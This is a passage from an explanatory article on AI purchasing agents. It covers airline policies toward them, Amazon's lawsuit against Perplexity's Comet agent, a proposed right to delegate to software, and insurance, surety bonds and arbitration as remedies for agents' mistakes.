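| Delta | Complete certain bookings, if Delta can authenticate it | The booking can go ahead, and the traveller is responsible for it |
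| American | Help with some purchases, while the airline monitors and sometimes blocks automated traffic | It depends on the tool |
| Southwest | Search and compare flights in ChatGPT | The purchase waits, because the traveller completes it on Southwest's site |

Shaikh reports in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents* that Bastian, Delta's chief executive, said the airline knows who a customer is but not who her agent is, and that it will let the agent do only what Delta knows she wants. His example was checking in for a flight, one of the acts that United considers a legal risk.

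Making customers responsible gives them a reason to set sensible limits, but it also makes them pay for mistakes they couldn't have prevented. A ban avoids those mistakes but gives up the business that agents would bring, which is small for now. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* cites Uber, where agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides out of 320 million trips and deliveries in one week, or about one in 635,000.

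The split extends beyond airlines. JPMorgan Chase barred outside agents from acting in customer accounts a month before United's ban, according to PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own*. Amazon blocks Meta's agent, Muse, while Walmart has partnered with it, according to The Indian Express's *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

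Amazon also sued Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders, and Amazon accused the company of covertly accessing customers' accounts. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred the agent from Amazon, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken a computer-fraud law.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents may lawfully use online platforms for their users. The court reasoned that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon, because Comet needs a user's direction to shop there, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping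 bot*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban in September.

Amazon then filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity told the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge dismissed some claims but let those about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

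The case is therefore still open. The August ruling concerned only a temporary ban under computer-fraud law. It didn't establish a right to use agents, require Amazon to serve them, or decide who pays when an agent orders the wrong thing.

### A right to delegate

Some scholars want the law to go further. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask whether people should be free to have software do what they may do themselves in their own accounts. They propose a revocable right, limited to what the user is already allowed to do. The agent would act as the user's representative and have no account or entitlement of its own.

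Their main argument concerns investment. Suppose Ana's company spends $2,000 adapting an agent to one marketplace and expects it to save $3,000. The marketplace can then demand $2,500 and threaten to block the agent if the company refuses. Paying is better than losing the $3,000 in savings, but it leaves the company $1,500 worse off than if it had never started. A company that foresees this won't make the investment. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

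Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements for deciding which agents may use a platform. If platforms decide, they can protect their systems and other customers, but they can also exploit users' dependence on them to extract concessions (the hold-up problem). If users decide, hold-up is less of a problem, but an agent's maker has too little reason to prevent harm to others, such as leaked data or overloaded servers. Zhang and Xu favour a third arrangement, in which a platform may block uncertified agents but may not refuse a certified one merely because it is automated.

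In their simulations, certification reduces the losses from both extremes. They chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so the results don't show how large the benefit would be for Amazon or United. The proposal also has the weaknesses of certification, since a lenient certifier would force platforms to admit bad agents.

Such a right would change little for the supplier. It would let Ana's company use an existing account through an agent, but it wouldn't require the supplier to give a stranger $1,200 of credit.

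### Insurance, bonds and arbitration

The supplier can buy trade credit insurance, which typically pays most of a debt when a customer fails to pay. It works less well if the company denies placing the order, because the insurer may not pay until someone has settled whether the debt is genuine.

Insurance doesn't make an unprofitable order profitable. Suppose a policy pays 90% of the $1,200 loss, or $1,080. If the chance of that loss is 5%, the insurer expects to pay $54, so it would have to charge more than the $30 the supplier earns. At 1%, it expects to pay $10.80, and the supplier may be willing to pay somewhat more than that to avoid a loss it can't easily absorb. Insurance also helps if the insurer has better evidence about the customer and can offer a lower price than the supplier's own estimate of the risk would suggest.

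Ana's company could insure against its agent's mistakes instead. In 2025, Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy suits an agent that gets worse after an update. It may not cover the mistakes of an agent that has always misread one stock list in a hundred, because that agent is performing as expected. The company should also read its existing policies, since some insurers now exclude losses from generative AI.

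A surety bond protects the other side. The company pays a surety, usually an insurer, to promise up to a fixed total to anyone the company fails to pay. If the surety pays a claim, it can recover the money from the company, so a solvent company still pays for its own mistakes. A $2,000 bond would cover the supplier's whole loss if no one else made a claim. But if a thief used the agent to cheat 20 suppliers of $1,200 each, splitting the bond equally would give each of them only $100.

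The American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol concerns whether the company owes the money at all, which neither insurance nor a bond settles. Arbitration is a private hearing whose result courts will normally enforce. It can settle whether the agent had authority and who bears the loss from a misread quantity, but it doesn't supply the money to pay the winner.

Arbitration also depends on consent, so if the company never authorised its agent to agree to arbitration, it can object that the clause doesn't bind it. The parties then have to argue about the agent's authority before anyone hears the dispute over the paper. The company can prevent this by listing arbitration among the permitted acts in the delegation credential, with a maximum claim and the name of someone other than Ana who will receive the notice.
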